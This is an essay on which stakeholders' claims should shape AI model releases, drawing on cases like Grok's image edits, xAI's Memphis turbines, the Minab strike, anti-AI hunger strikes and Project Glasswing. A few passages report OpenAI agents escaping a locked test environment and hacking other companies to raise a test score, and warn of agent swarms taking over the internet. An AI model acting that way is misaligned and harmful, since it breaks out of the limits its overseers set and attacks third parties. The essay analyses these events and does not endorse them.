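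The user who asked for the picture is still the main wrongdoer, but that doesn't excuse the company. The company's share of the blame depends on how likely the misuse was, how much its product contributed and how much prevention would have burdened other people. A filter that blocks every picture of a person in swimwear would inconvenience an advertising agency working on a swimwear campaign. That burden is real, but it is small compared with the harm to a woman who finds an AI-generated picture of herself undressed in her replies.

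This reasoning gives a different result for a developer that publishes its model's weights. Like the shop, it never sees the requests and can't refuse them, but it is still responsible for misuse because it chose to give up that control. Since the release is its last chance to prevent the harm, it should weigh predictable misuse more heavily before release than a developer that can still add a filter later.

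### Neighbours of xAI's data centre in Memphis

Grok also affects people who live near the machines that run it. In the summer of 2024 xAI opened a data centre called Colossus in south Memphis, Tennessee, near Boxtown, a mostly Black neighbourhood that already had a lot of polluting industry. The local grid couldn't supply enough electricity in time, so the company brought in gas turbines. The Southern Environmental Law Center, a legal charity, counted 35 of them in aerial photographs in the spring of 2025, and none had an air permit. The county's health department had held that temporary turbines could run for up to a year without a permit.

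Gas turbines emit nitrogen oxides, which help form smog and can make asthma worse. Nobody has shown how much illness these turbines caused. Tests that the city commissioned in June 2025 found no dangerous levels of the pollutants they measured, but they did not measure ozone, the main ingredient of smog.

The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, announced that month that it intended to sue. On 2 July the county granted a permit for 15 turbines, with limits on emissions. xAI launched its next model, Grok 4, a week later. The company then expanded across the state line into Southaven, Mississippi, where the county health department in Memphis has no authority over the company's turbines.

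The residents were dependent stakeholders for most of that year and never quite became definitive ones. The local government was their natural guardian, but city leaders also wanted the investment and tax revenue. A guardian that gains from the project may press only part of the claim.

Few people would deny that residents are entitled to object to unpermitted turbines, but it is less obvious that their objection bears on a model's release. The model has already been trained by launch day, so withholding it won't undo the pollution residents have breathed. The residents wanted cleaner air, which filters or a grid connection could provide without delaying Grok 4. On this view, their claim belongs with the air regulator, and a launch committee would be a slow and badly informed substitute.

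This is mostly right, but it leaves out the electricity a model uses to answer users after its launch. A free launch to hundreds of millions of people uses much more electricity than a small trial. A company also uses temporary turbines rather than wait for the grid because it has models to train and launch.

A developer can ask whether a different launch would change the emissions from the turbines that power its data centre. If serving everyone in March would require ten more turbines, for example, and waiting until September would require none, the neighbours' claim bears directly on the launch date. If the electricity supply would be the same either way, the claim should go to whoever runs the site. The question is harder to answer for a developer that rents computers from a cloud company, because its model shares the building with thousands of other customers' software. That developer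 could still ask how the cloud company powers the building before signing the contract, when the developer has the most bargaining power.

### Civilians in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit a primary school in the southern town of Minab. Reports of the death toll vary. A United Nations mission counted 157 dead, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), and most reports say at least 120 were children.

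AI's role in the Minab school strike is much less certain than some headlines suggest. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), published in a partisan newsletter, relies on a Bloomberg investigation that cited officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review. Those officials described several causes, including old satellite images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) explains that the site had changed and the military hadn't properly updated its records. EconoTimes reports Bloomberg's finding that Maven, the Pentagon's targeting software, recommended the school site as a target. It also quotes the retired general David Petraeus, who believes that a human made the final decision, but his belief is not evidence from the inquiry.

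*Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude was embedded in Maven, Palantir's targeting platform. Dario Amodei said in June that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played. Outlook India reported in September that Palantir sees no evidence that its software was at fault. Public reports don't establish whether Claude handled any information about the school, or whether the people who approved the strike saw anything it produced. Newsweek reported that the Pentagon still hadn't released its findings as of 26 November.

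Before the strike, these children were non-stakeholders to any AI developer. Their families now have an urgent claim on the United States government that most people would recognise. It is disputed whether they also have a claim on a developer. The families never used its product or signed anything, and the developer may have dealt only with a contractor or a ministry. American law makes it very hard for foreign civilians to sue over combat, so a court is unlikely to act as their guardian. The UN mission speaks for them, but its power is mostly normative.

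The ordinary duty not to injure people extends to strangers, so the families could have a moral claim on Anthropic even without a contract. Whether they do depends on how Claude was used that day. They have a serious claim if an analyst relied on Claude's summary instead of checking a recent photograph. If Claude only translated a weather report, they have no more claim on Anthropic than on the company that made the officers' keyboards. The families can't find out which happened, because the military controls the records.

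The families therefore have at least a claim that somebody should find out. As a condition of supply, a developer could require a military to keep records of what the model produced and to tell the developer, in confidence, when the model contributed to civilian deaths. The main objection is that elected governments should answer for war, and that a company shouldn't supervise an army. That is a good reason to deny the developer any veto over targets, but it doesn't oblige the developer to sell a product whose effects it can never learn.

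The strike hasn't led to any known change in a model's release. President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products on 27 February, the day before the strike, with months to phase them out. He did so after the company refused to lift its bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, neither of which would cover an attack that a person approved. After the strike, US Central Command tightened its targeting procedures, and it now uses more AI to check intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026).

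### What changed a product, and how quickly

| Claimants | Start | Change | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's users | Removal in August 2025 | OpenAI restored the model to subscribers, for six months | Days |
| People in Grok's images | Editing feature in late December 2025 | X limited the feature to subscribers, then said it would block revealing edits of real people | About two weeks, then three |
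| Children on Character.AI | Sewell Setzer's death in February 2024 | The company restricted sexual chats, then ended open-ended chats for under-18s | 8 months, then 21 |
| Neighbours in Memphis | Turbines in the summer of 2024 | The county set emission limits; no known change to a Grok release | About a year |
| Civilians in Minab | Strike in February 2026 | The military changed its procedures; no known change to a model's release | None by early December 2026 |

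How quickly these claims were met had little to do with their severity. Paying customers who missed a chatbot got what they wanted within days, while the families of children killed in Minab have received nothing from any AI developer. These are five famous cases, and most complaints never reach a newspaper, so the times are weak evidence of how long a typical claim takes. But they are what the salience model would predict if power counts for more than the other attributes.

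The GPT-4o users needed no guardian, because they could cancel their subscriptions. The women in Grok's images had governments that could block the product nationwide. The families suing Character.AI had to go through the courts first, and the company fought over arbitration before any jury could hear the Texas case. Legitimacy doesn't explain the difference between the women and the families. Few people thought the families' complaint was improper, yet they waited more than a year longer than the women for the larger change.

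How hard each change was for the company probably mattered as well. OpenAI still had GPT-4o and only had to switch it back on for subscribers, while Character.AI had to stop offering its main service to about two million users. A developer that responds quickly to one complaint and slowly to another may be reacting more to the difficulty of the remedy than to the people asking for it.

The claimants also differed in how many parties stood between them and the developer. The children used Character.AI's chatbots directly. In the Grok case there was one user in between, and in Minab there was a contractor and a military chain of command. Each additional party makes the facts harder to establish. In Memphis there was no one in between, because xAI ran the turbines itself, but the regulator could reduce the harm without any change to the model.

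In all three cases where a product changed, the company worked out what to do after the scandal had begun. According to the State of Connecticut, attorneys general wrote to 13 AI companies, including OpenAI, xAI and Character.AI's owner, asking for safety testing, recall procedures and clear warnings. A recall procedure could list in advance the reports that would make a company switch a feature off. If X had had one for image editing, it might have switched the feature off after the first few women complained, before any minister had heard of them.

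## Warnings of catastrophe and parties who cannot speak

Unlike the women in Grok's pictures, someone who warns of a catastrophe can't show people the harm, because it hasn't happened yet. Mitchell and colleagues used such a person to illustrate the demanding stakeholder, who has urgency but neither power nor legitimacy. They imagined a lone picketer outside Acme, a chemical company, warning on a sign that the world is about to end and that Acme is the cause. The picketer may greatly irritate the managers, but they will give the claim passing attention at most.

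This is probably a good prediction of what the managers would do. As advice, it is persuasive mainly because readers assume the picketer is wrong. If the sign said that a tank behind the building was leaking, the managers should send someone to look, even if their opinion of the picketer hadn't improved.

### Hunger strikes outside the laboratories

On 1 September 2025, the activist Guido Reichstadter began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco. According to The San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers in SF and London* (2025), he wanted Anthropic to stop endangering lives by developing AI and to use its resources to end the global race through international negotiations. He also wanted Dario Amodei to explain why he believed he had the right to risk other people's lives. Reichstadter gave a security guard a letter asking Amodei for a meeting. Two weeks later, the company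 had not publicly responded.

Michaël Trazzi, a former AI researcher, began a hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London office a few days after Reichstadter began his, and Denys Sheremet joined him. In a statement reposted by Remmelt (2025) in *Hunger strike #2, this time in front of DeepMind*, Trazzi said he was there "because we are in an emergency". He asked for less than Reichstadter did, wanting DeepMind to halt development only if the other companies did the same. He ended his strike on medical advice after fainting.

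A hunger strike is strong evidence that someone is sincere, but it doesn't show that the danger they warn of is real. A company also has a fair reason not to bargain with hunger strikers, since a concession might encourage others to risk their health. But Anthropic could have answered Reichstadter's question in public without conceding anything. He asked for an explanation, which would have been a reasonable request even if the chance of catastrophe was small. Amodei had himself signed a statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority.

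In January 2026 a Bloomberg journalist asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if all the other big AI companies were willing. "I think so," he replied, according to *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026), a blog post quoting the writer Robert Wright. *Stop The AI Race March* describes this as the main thing its organisers had asked for outside DeepMind in September, and they now want the same commitment from every other chief executive. The protest may not have influenced Hassabis, who said he had long hoped that companies would collaborate at this stage and may already have agreed with part of what the protesters wanted at the time.

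A few opponents of AI have been accused of threatening violence. Fortune (2026) reports that callers told police a co-founder of Stop AI had threatened to murder people at OpenAI's offices. Pause AI, which had split from Stop AI's founders over tactics, rejects breaking the law. In the salience model, a credible threat of violence turns a demanding stakeholder into a dangerous one, who should get more attention from managers. OpenAI had to protect its staff, but a threat is not evidence about the risks of AI, and it does not weaken the arguments of protesters who have threatened nobody.

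### How the warnings gained standing

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked testing environment and hacked at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. The agents were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the breach rattled Sam Altman and that OpenAI paused its model training.

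A week later, employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. It had 1,134 signatories on the first day (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026) and more than 1,200 by the next (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). Amodei signed it, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. OpenAI said in its own statement that the world might at some point need to pace AI progress (quoted in thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). SmarterX, a company that covers AI for businesses, remarked that the signers "are not fringe voices". Their standing is a good reason to read the letter, but it doesn't establish how serious the risk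 is.

In September, Amodei called for companies to slow how fast they improve their models (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). He wrote that progress had sped up drastically since the summer because AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI. He was also alarmed by the attack on Hugging Face, and feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents that behaved just as badly could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. Altman and Elon Musk agreed that development should slow (AFP, *Anthropic boss calls for AI slowdown, Altman and Musk agree*). The four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, according to Berkowitz's *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026).

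On 12 November four non-profits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, asked a San Francisco court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business from developing or deploying new models. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) explains that the suit relies on California's unfair competition law. The non-profits allege that the companies endanger public health, interfere with the use of property such as computer systems, and have forced the non-profits to divert resources from other work. They also cite the companies' admissions that AI could destroy humanity. Reichstadter had made much the same argument outside Anthropic, complaining that its chief executive acknowledged the danger. The headline of Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit* (2026) focuses on bioweapons and cyberattacks, which a judge may find easier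 to assess than human extinction.

At the end of November, Amodei outlined legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, place outside evaluators inside companies, and limit how fast AI could improve itself.

| Who asked | What they wanted | Early response |
|---|---|---|
| Reichstadter, September 2025 | Anthropic to stop, work to end the race, and explain itself | No public reply in the first two weeks |
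| Trazzi, September 2025 | DeepMind to halt if its rivals did | Hassabis told an interviewer "I think so" four months later |
| AI company employees, July 2026 | Government support for tools to slow development | OpenAI and Anthropic issued statements of support |
| Amodei, September 2026 | A slower pace, with outside evaluators and coordination between companies and governments | The biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours |
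| Public Citizen and others, November 2026 | A court order against new models | No immediate comment from the companies |

The claim that AI is dangerous seems to have gained legitimacy as more important people made it, but those people also asked for less. The executives endorsed a version of the warning that let them carry on with their business. Reichstadter wanted Anthropic to stop, while Amodei still considers a pause infeasible and undesirable.

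The evidence had also improved. When the hunger strikers warned of AI escaping human control, they were mostly making a prediction, but by the time Amodei wrote, agents had escaped from a test and attacked other companies. He argued that slowing down would have made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones, and he compared studying them to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. So the companies' change of mind was partly a reasonable response to events.

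The new evidence doesn't explain everything, though. Hassabis gave his answer six months before OpenAI disclosed the attacks, and Anthropic didn't need new evidence to explain why it thought itself entitled to risk other people's lives. If legitimacy is a shared perception, a warning can gain it through better evidence or because more respectable people repeat it. A manager who notices only that a warning has become respectable can't tell which has happened.

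### Objections to the calls for a slower pace

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). Regulatory capture means an industry controls the rules meant to restrain it, often at the expense of smaller rivals. A company with thousands of employees can afford audits and embedded evaluators more easily than a start-up with twenty, so rules that Anthropic proposes could protect it from competition.

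In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026), who wants much tougher regulation, shares some of this suspicion. Karpf thinks that Amodei's concern is genuine but that every part of the September plan benefits Anthropic. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who sit inside banks. Karpf replies that banks have those supervisors only because the government requires them, and that this sort of monitoring doesn't work without the government's power to impose fines. Karpf also expects that evaluators who earn a fifth of what Anthropic's staff earn will eventually apply for jobs there, and thinks the arrangement would resemble Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron, the energy company whose fraudulent accounts the firm audited.

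These are good reasons to be careful about who writes the rules and who pays the evaluators. They don't show that the danger is imaginary, since OpenAI's agents did attack Hugging Face, regardless of who profits from regulation. The charge of capture also fits some speakers much better than others. Public Citizen, for example, wants a court to stop Anthropic along with its rivals, so it is unlikely to be trying to help Anthropic.

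Swenson says Trump supports rapid AI development to keep the United States ahead of China, and Amodei agrees that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Delay could also lead to more deaths if AI helps to cure diseases. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, objects that Amodei's plan doesn't go far enough. Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, think that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so they want the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international deal. If the deal failed and China seemed determined to race, they would have the United States resume research as slowly as it could without losing.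 Amodei, who is Anthropic's chief executive, and these forecasters have all thought hard about the subject and still disagree about whether to pause at all, so a manager can't settle the matter by listening to whoever seems best informed.

### Testing a warning apart from its source

A defender of the 1997 paper could say that managers need some filter. People have predicted the end of the world for thousands of years, and a company that investigated every such warning would have little time for other work. The speaker's identity is a quick and often useful clue to whether a warning is credible. An engineer who works on an unreleased model knows things about it that a protester can't.

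But a filter based on standing can shut out people who are right. In 1959 fishermen in Minamata, Japan, protested against a chemical company, Chisso, whose waste they blamed for a disease that was crippling and killing people in the area. That year the company's doctor fed waste from the factory to a cat, and it developed the disease. Chisso kept the result secret, and the government did not officially name the company's mercury as the cause until 1968. Unlike the picketer outside Acme, the fishermen could point to sick neighbours. Still, Chisso learned more about whether they were right from the experiment with the cat than it could have from their social position.

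Eesley and Lenox proposed judging claims separately from the people who make them. For a warning, this could mean giving it to a reviewer without the sender's name. The reviewer would ask what would have to happen for the warning to come true, whether any of it has happened already, and how hard it would be to check. If a picketer's sign says only that the world is about to end, the reviewer can't answer these questions and can set the warning aside until the picketer says more. But if the warning is that agents might break out of a test and attack other companies, a developer can look for that behaviour on an isolated network.

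The more a claimant asks of a company, the more evidence the company should require. Reichstadter's request for an explanation needed hardly any. A request for an extra test needs a plausible account of what could go wrong, and a demand to halt all development needs far more, because so many people would lose something if it were mistaken. If the standard didn't rise with the request, anyone who described a terrible enough disaster could justify any demand. The company can't wait for proof of an extinction, but it can look for smaller failures of the same kind. The attack on Hugging Face seems to have been one.

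Removing names doesn't work for every warning. If an employee reports that an unreleased model lied to its testers, outsiders may have to decide whether to trust the employee, because they can't examine the model. The developer holds most of the evidence, so a protester's warning will usually look weaker than an insider's even when both are correct. A developer that keeps its test results secret can't fairly dismiss protesters for lacking evidence. Outside evaluators with access to the models would help, provided somebody other than the developer pays them.

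### Future people

A woman who will be born in 2100 has no power over a developer today and can't find any delay unacceptable. In the salience model she is a non-stakeholder, like a job applicant whom a screening model will assess next spring. The applicant will be able to complain then, but the executives who made the decision will probably be dead by the time the woman can.

Dodson notes that most stakeholder analyses leave out both future generations and the natural environment, and gives several possible reasons, including that future people have no identity yet and don't appear on a balance sheet. Their lack of identity is a weak reason to leave them out of a release decision. If a model could help someone design a lasting new virus, its developer can consider the harm to future people without knowing who they will be.

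Extinction is a harder case, because the woman would then never be born. Philosophers disagree about whether anyone can wrong a person by preventing her from existing. A developer doesn't have to resolve this before taking the risk seriously, since the same event would kill everyone alive.

Future people can have guardians, such as Wales's Future Generations Commissioner, who advises public bodies on the long-term effects of their decisions. But a guardian of future people is unusually hard to correct. If a lawyer misdescribes the schoolteacher's complaint about fake sexual pictures, she can object, whereas nobody born in 2100 can contradict a person who speaks for them now. Both sides of the argument about pace can claim to represent future people. One side can point to people who will never live if AI causes a catastrophe, and the other to patients who will die in 2035 if a cure comes late.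 Claiming to be their guardian strengthens neither case. It would help to estimate how much a delay would reduce the risk and how long it would hold up the cures.

### The natural environment

The 1997 paper had put nature in the dependent class. Driscoll and Starik (2004) wanted to place it much higher, as the firm's "primary and primordial stakeholder". They revised the attributes of power, legitimacy and urgency to accommodate it, and added a fourth, proximity, meaning how near a party is to the firm.

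Proximity is useful for finding some of the harm an AI company does. A developer choosing a site for a data centre should look at the river that will supply its cooling water and at the people and animals that depend on it. Proximity is a much less convincing way to rank claims. Carbon dioxide from the data centre's turbines warms the climate for everyone, including farmers on the other side of the world. Future people are distant in time, so a developer that prioritised whatever was near would give them even less weight.

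Even if nature counts as a primordial stakeholder, a developer still has to ask what a particular release would change, as it must for the neighbours in Memphis. Every company depends on breathable air, but few launches put it at risk.

Haigh and Griffiths (2009) made a strategic case for nature instead of a moral one. They argued that climate change gives the natural environment power, legitimacy, urgency and proximity, because extreme weather can damage businesses. This might persuade an executive who doesn't care about nature for its own sake. But if a developer's emissions help to flood a village while its own offices stay dry, the strategic argument gives it little reason to care.

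Nature usually depends on guardians. According to *The natural environment as a salient stakeholder* (2007), people tend to see it as passive, so regulators have to represent it or the public has to demand its protection, as when an oil spill leaves wildlife visibly distressed. A data centre that slowly lowers the water table causes no such visible distress, so the damage may attract no guardian for years.

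Phillips and Reichart (2000) denied that nature is a stakeholder, because they thought only humans could take part in the cooperation that creates duties of fairness. They thought a firm should still protect nature when the firm's human stakeholders care about it. That seems plausible for a rock face that climbers enjoy, but less so for a seabird covered in oil, which suffers whether or not any human cares.

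### Retired AI models

In *Commitments on Model Deprecation and Preservation* (2025), Anthropic made commitments about its own models in case they have interests. It promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists, so it could bring a model back if retiring it turns out to have been a mistake. It also promised to interview each model before retiring it and to record any preferences the model expresses about future models. Anthropic did not commit to acting on those preferences, and because it trains the models, it has a large influence on the preferences they express.

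## Rules for deciding whose claims shape a release

Anthropic asks models it is retiring for their views without promising to act on them. Developers can consult people about a launch in the same way, but a claim shapes the release only if it leads the developer to do something it wouldn't otherwise have done.

A claim can block a launch, or delay it until the developer has fixed a fault. It can let the launch go ahead with a condition, such as a filter. It can also require notice, so that people have time to prepare, or secure a remedy, such as compensation or the quick removal of a picture. Someone with a strong claim to one of these may have no claim to another. For example, a translator may deserve notice of a launch but have no right to block it.

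### A photo editor ready to launch

Suppose a developer has finished a photo-editing model that will handle 20 million edits of real people a week. Its tests suggest that 0.05% of these, or 10,000 a week, will be sexual images made without the person's consent. Engineers need three weeks to build a filter that stops 90% of them. If the developer launches now, users will make 30,000 such images before the filter is ready, but if it waits, they will make none in that time. Once the filter is running, users will make 1,000 a week in either case.

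Four parties have an interest in the decision. A fashion retailer, one of the developer's largest customers, has a contract for access and has booked a sales campaign for launch week. The people who would appear in the sexual images do not know that the model exists. Illustrators expect to lose commissions to it, and some say the developer trained it on their pictures without asking. A man stands alone outside the office with a sign saying that nobody will be able to trust a photograph again.

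### Counting the salience attributes

The attribute count gives a claim more influence the more of three attributes managers see in the party making it: power, legitimacy and urgency. The retailer has all three. The illustrators have urgency, and legitimacy too if managers accept their complaint, while the protester has only urgency. The people who would be depicted have none, since they aren't asking for anything. A thoughtful manager might credit them with legitimacy and urgency by imagining what they would say if they knew, but the retailer would still come first.

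The best defence of this rule is that it uses facts a company can collect in an afternoon, and that a company that ignores powerful parties may soon be unable to help anyone. But the rule lets a customer's size decide whose claim comes first. The retailer ranks above the people in the pictures only because it can take a lot of money elsewhere. A small dress shop with the same contract and campaign date would have only legitimacy and urgency, so on the generous reading it would tie with those people.

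### Admitting only morally legitimate claims

Another rule lets a claim influence the release if and only if there is good moral reason to honour it. Power and deadlines don't matter under this rule, so the retailer can't gain more influence by becoming a bigger customer.

The retailer still passes, because the developer made it a promise. That promise may entitle the retailer to compensation for a late launch, but it can't entitle the retailer to a launch that exposes other people to abuse. The people who would be depicted pass because everyone owes ordinary duties to strangers. The illustrators' complaint about copying may pass, but their complaint about competition probably doesn't. The protester passes if his warning has merit, regardless of who he is.

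Three or four claims have now passed, and the rule doesn't rank them. If the developer decides what counts as a good moral reason, it can save money by concluding that the illustrators have none.

### Putting the gravest harm first

The severity rule ranks claims by how grave a harm is, how many people it reaches and how hard it is to put right. It puts the people who would be depicted first, since nobody can take back a sexual image once strangers have copied it. The illustrators come next, because losing a livelihood is serious but money can partly make up for it. The retailer, which faces a late campaign, comes after them. The protester is hard to place. A general loss of trust in photographs would affect everyone, but one more editing tool may add little to it, and he has offered no evidence that it would add more.

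The rule's great advantage is that it gives the retailer no extra priority for telephoning the chief executive and doesn't penalize a woman for never having heard of the model.

The severity rule's main weakness is that it sets no point at which to stop delaying a release. The filter lets through 1,000 images a week, each as bad for the person in it as before, and after thirty weeks these will amount to another 30,000. A developer that always put severe harm before everything else could never launch. Under a more sensible version of the rule, the developer would consider what further delay would achieve. If another three weeks of work would raise the filter's success rate from 90% to 99%, that delay would prevent 3,000 images. Three weeks more, to reach 99.9%, would prevent 300. Each delay would hold up the same 60 million edits, nearly all of them harmless, so at some point the gain becomes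 too small to justify the wait.

### Putting marginalised groups first

*Thought Experiments for Conceptual Work* takes a rule from critical race theory for cases where stakeholders' perspectives conflict. The rule gives priority to stakeholders from a systemically marginalised group, provided the marginalisation is relevant to the problem the system deals with.

Designers who rely on their own sense of who matters tend to leave out the same people repeatedly. This rule corrects for that openly, so others can dispute it. Kaminski and Malgieri (2025), in *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance*, add that harms from AI often fall on whole groups and are often discriminatory. They describe how American and European law has recently begun to give those groups a say. Colorado's law on facial recognition, for example, created a task force that had to include representatives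 of affected people.

Sexual images of this kind mostly show women and girls, so the rule would give priority to most of the people depicted. But a male teacher whose pupils make such a picture of him would get no priority, though he suffers much the same harm. An illustrator who chose her trade because a disability keeps her at home might rank above him, even though she would lose some commissions and he might lose his career. The protester's rank would depend on his background, which is irrelevant to whether people will stop trusting photographs.

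Belonging to a marginalised group is therefore an imperfect guide to how badly a release will hurt someone. The rule works better for deciding whom to look for and listen to first. Ajmani and colleagues wrote it to guide designers on whose perspective to prioritise, and designers can consider a perspective first without letting it decide the result.

### Giving a say to everyone affected

The all-affected principle holds that everyone affected by a decision should be able to influence it. Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, trace it to a maxim of Roman law that what touches all must be approved by all. In his 2007 article *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives*, the philosopher Robert Goodin gave the principle a very demanding form, in which everyone in the world should have a vote, through representatives, on every decision that could possibly affect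 them.

Whom a decision affects depends on what the voters decide, which depends on who the voters are. If only the people actually affected could vote, nobody could list the voters until after the election. Goodin avoided this circle by including everyone "possibly" affected, meaning everyone whom any of the possible outcomes might affect. For the photo editor, that is anyone whose picture somebody might upload, along with the users, the illustrators and the retailer's staff. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* argues that Goodin's version is the only coherent one, but that it can no longer serve the principle's purpose of setting the boundaries of a group that makes decisions together.

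Goodin was writing about governments, but most of the other contributors to Fung and Gray's volume extend the principle to organizations such as companies and charities. This is appealing because people affected by a decision get a say in it without first having to persuade the developer that their complaint is justified.

But a vote can easily go against the people with the most to lose. Suppose 10 million users want the editor now, and each of the 30,000 images would show a different person. If everyone votes in their own interest, the users win by more than 300 to one. Fung and Gray report a similar objection from the political theorist Anna Stilz, that minorities may lack the votes to defend themselves. The people who would be depicted are in an even worse position, because they don't know they will be. Each would see only a tiny chance of being harmed, and might well vote to launch.

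Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle*, consider weighting votes by how much a decision affects each person. A depicted person's vote would have to count for at least 334 users' votes to change the result. That doesn't seem excessive when a user loses only three weeks of photo editing, but whoever sets the weights has to judge how badly the launch would affect each person, which is the judgement the vote was supposed to replace.

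Fung and Gray also describe weaker versions of the principle. A company might let affected people speak, or accept a duty to review how its decision would affect them. The principle can also serve as a "democratic tripwire", meaning that somebody should investigate if a decision threatens a person's important interests and that person has no influence over it. This would cover the people in the photo editor's pictures without requiring a worldwide vote.

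| Rule | Retailer | People who would be depicted | Illustrators | Protester |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute count | First, with three attributes | Last, with none; joint second if managers imagine their complaint | Second, if managers accept their complaint | One attribute |
| Moral legitimacy | Admitted, because of its contract | Admitted | Admitted for copying, probably not for competition | Admitted if his warning has substance |
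| Severity | Third | First | Second | No clear place without evidence |
| Marginalised groups first | No priority | Priority for most | Priority for some | Depends on his background |
| All affected | A vote for each of its staff | One vote each, or more if votes carry weights | One vote each, or more if votes carry weights | One vote |

### When waiting stops helping

On these figures, the developer should wait. Waiting three weeks would spare people 30,000 sexual images and would mostly delay photo edits and a sales campaign. After the Grok episode, the company also couldn't call the misuse unforeseeable.

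The case for waiting depends on the engineers being able to build the filter before anyone uses the product, not on how good the filter is. If it stopped only half of the images, users would make 5,000 a week once it was in place, with or without the wait, and waiting would still avoid 30,000.

Suppose they can't, because the filter has to learn from three weeks of live requests. Launching today would then produce 30,000 images in three weeks and 1,000 a week after that. Launching three weeks from now would produce the same numbers later, so the delay would inconvenience the retailer and do almost nothing for the people in the pictures.

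Those people would still have the most serious claim, but they would need something other than delay. If 1% of the expected traffic was enough to train the filter, the developer could open the editor to that share, which would produce about 300 images during training. It could also launch everything except edits of real people. That option is worth considering under the original figures too, since the retailer might be able to run part of its campaign with pictures of clothes on hangers.

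The illustrators gain little from a three-week delay in any version of the example. They need payment or a way to keep their pictures out of the training data, and a developer that considers only the launch date will miss this.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, and said it did not plan to make it generally available. The model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. It found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker remotely crash any machine running it.

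Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gave a chosen group access to a model so that its members could repair their software before attackers had similar tools. The eleven launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to groups that look after open-source software.

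Anthropic said that the skills that help defenders would also help attackers if everyone had them. In its report on the model, it added that its Responsible Scaling Policy had not required the restriction and that it considered the risk of catastrophe low. The company deserves credit for restricting the model anyway, but different executives could have launched it without breaking the policy.

The restriction probably made most people safer than a general launch would have. They still bore the risk that attackers would get the model, or build one like it, before anyone repaired the software they relied on. According to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*, a small group of unauthorised users gained access to the model on the day of the announcement. In Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026), Bruce Schneier and David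 Lie argued that Mythos was likely to be weakest at finding flaws by itself in unusual software, such as that used in medical devices, industrial controls and regional banks, but that an attacker who knew the field could make up for this. If Anthropic missed something in the software that runs a hospital, they wrote, people "who never had a say" would suffer the consequences.

Hospital patients and most governments had no part in choosing the partners. Anthropic said it had been talking to American officials. The Decoder reports concern in Europe that regulators had too little technical detail to assess the risks. It also reports that the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio was troubled that companies rather than regulators were deciding how to handle those risks.

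It is hard to tell which rule Anthropic followed, because ranking claims by power and ranking them by severity favour many of the same organisations. Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic and supply it with computing power, so counting attributes would put them near the top. But their software also runs in hospitals and power stations, so repairing it first protects many people. Schneier and Lie themselves called it sensible to start with the largest vendors. The money for open-source groups fits the severity rule better, since the volunteers who maintain free code have little power.

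In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) said that a successful attack on any partner's code could be catastrophic, and that for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. It also acknowledged that the first group had not represented power, water and healthcare well. This reasoning is close to ranking by severity, with heavy emphasis on the number of people affected. A flaw in a rare type of ventilator might kill everyone who depends on one, yet affect far fewer than 100 million people. Under the UN's test, the gravity of that harm would be enough to make it severe.

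A rule that put marginalised groups first would probably have given poor countries' health services the model sooner. Goodin's rule would have given the whole world a vote, which would have taken far too long when similar models were months away. There were other options besides a vote and a decision by Anthropic. Schneier and Lie asked for independent audits, published performance figures, including false-alarm rates, and paid access for academic and civil-society researchers. OpenAI offered its own security model to thousands of vetted defenders, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree*. Wider access protects more systems but also gives more people a chance to leak or misuse the model. Anthropic and OpenAI reached different answers, and nobody independent of both companies was responsible for comparing them.

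### When a government decides

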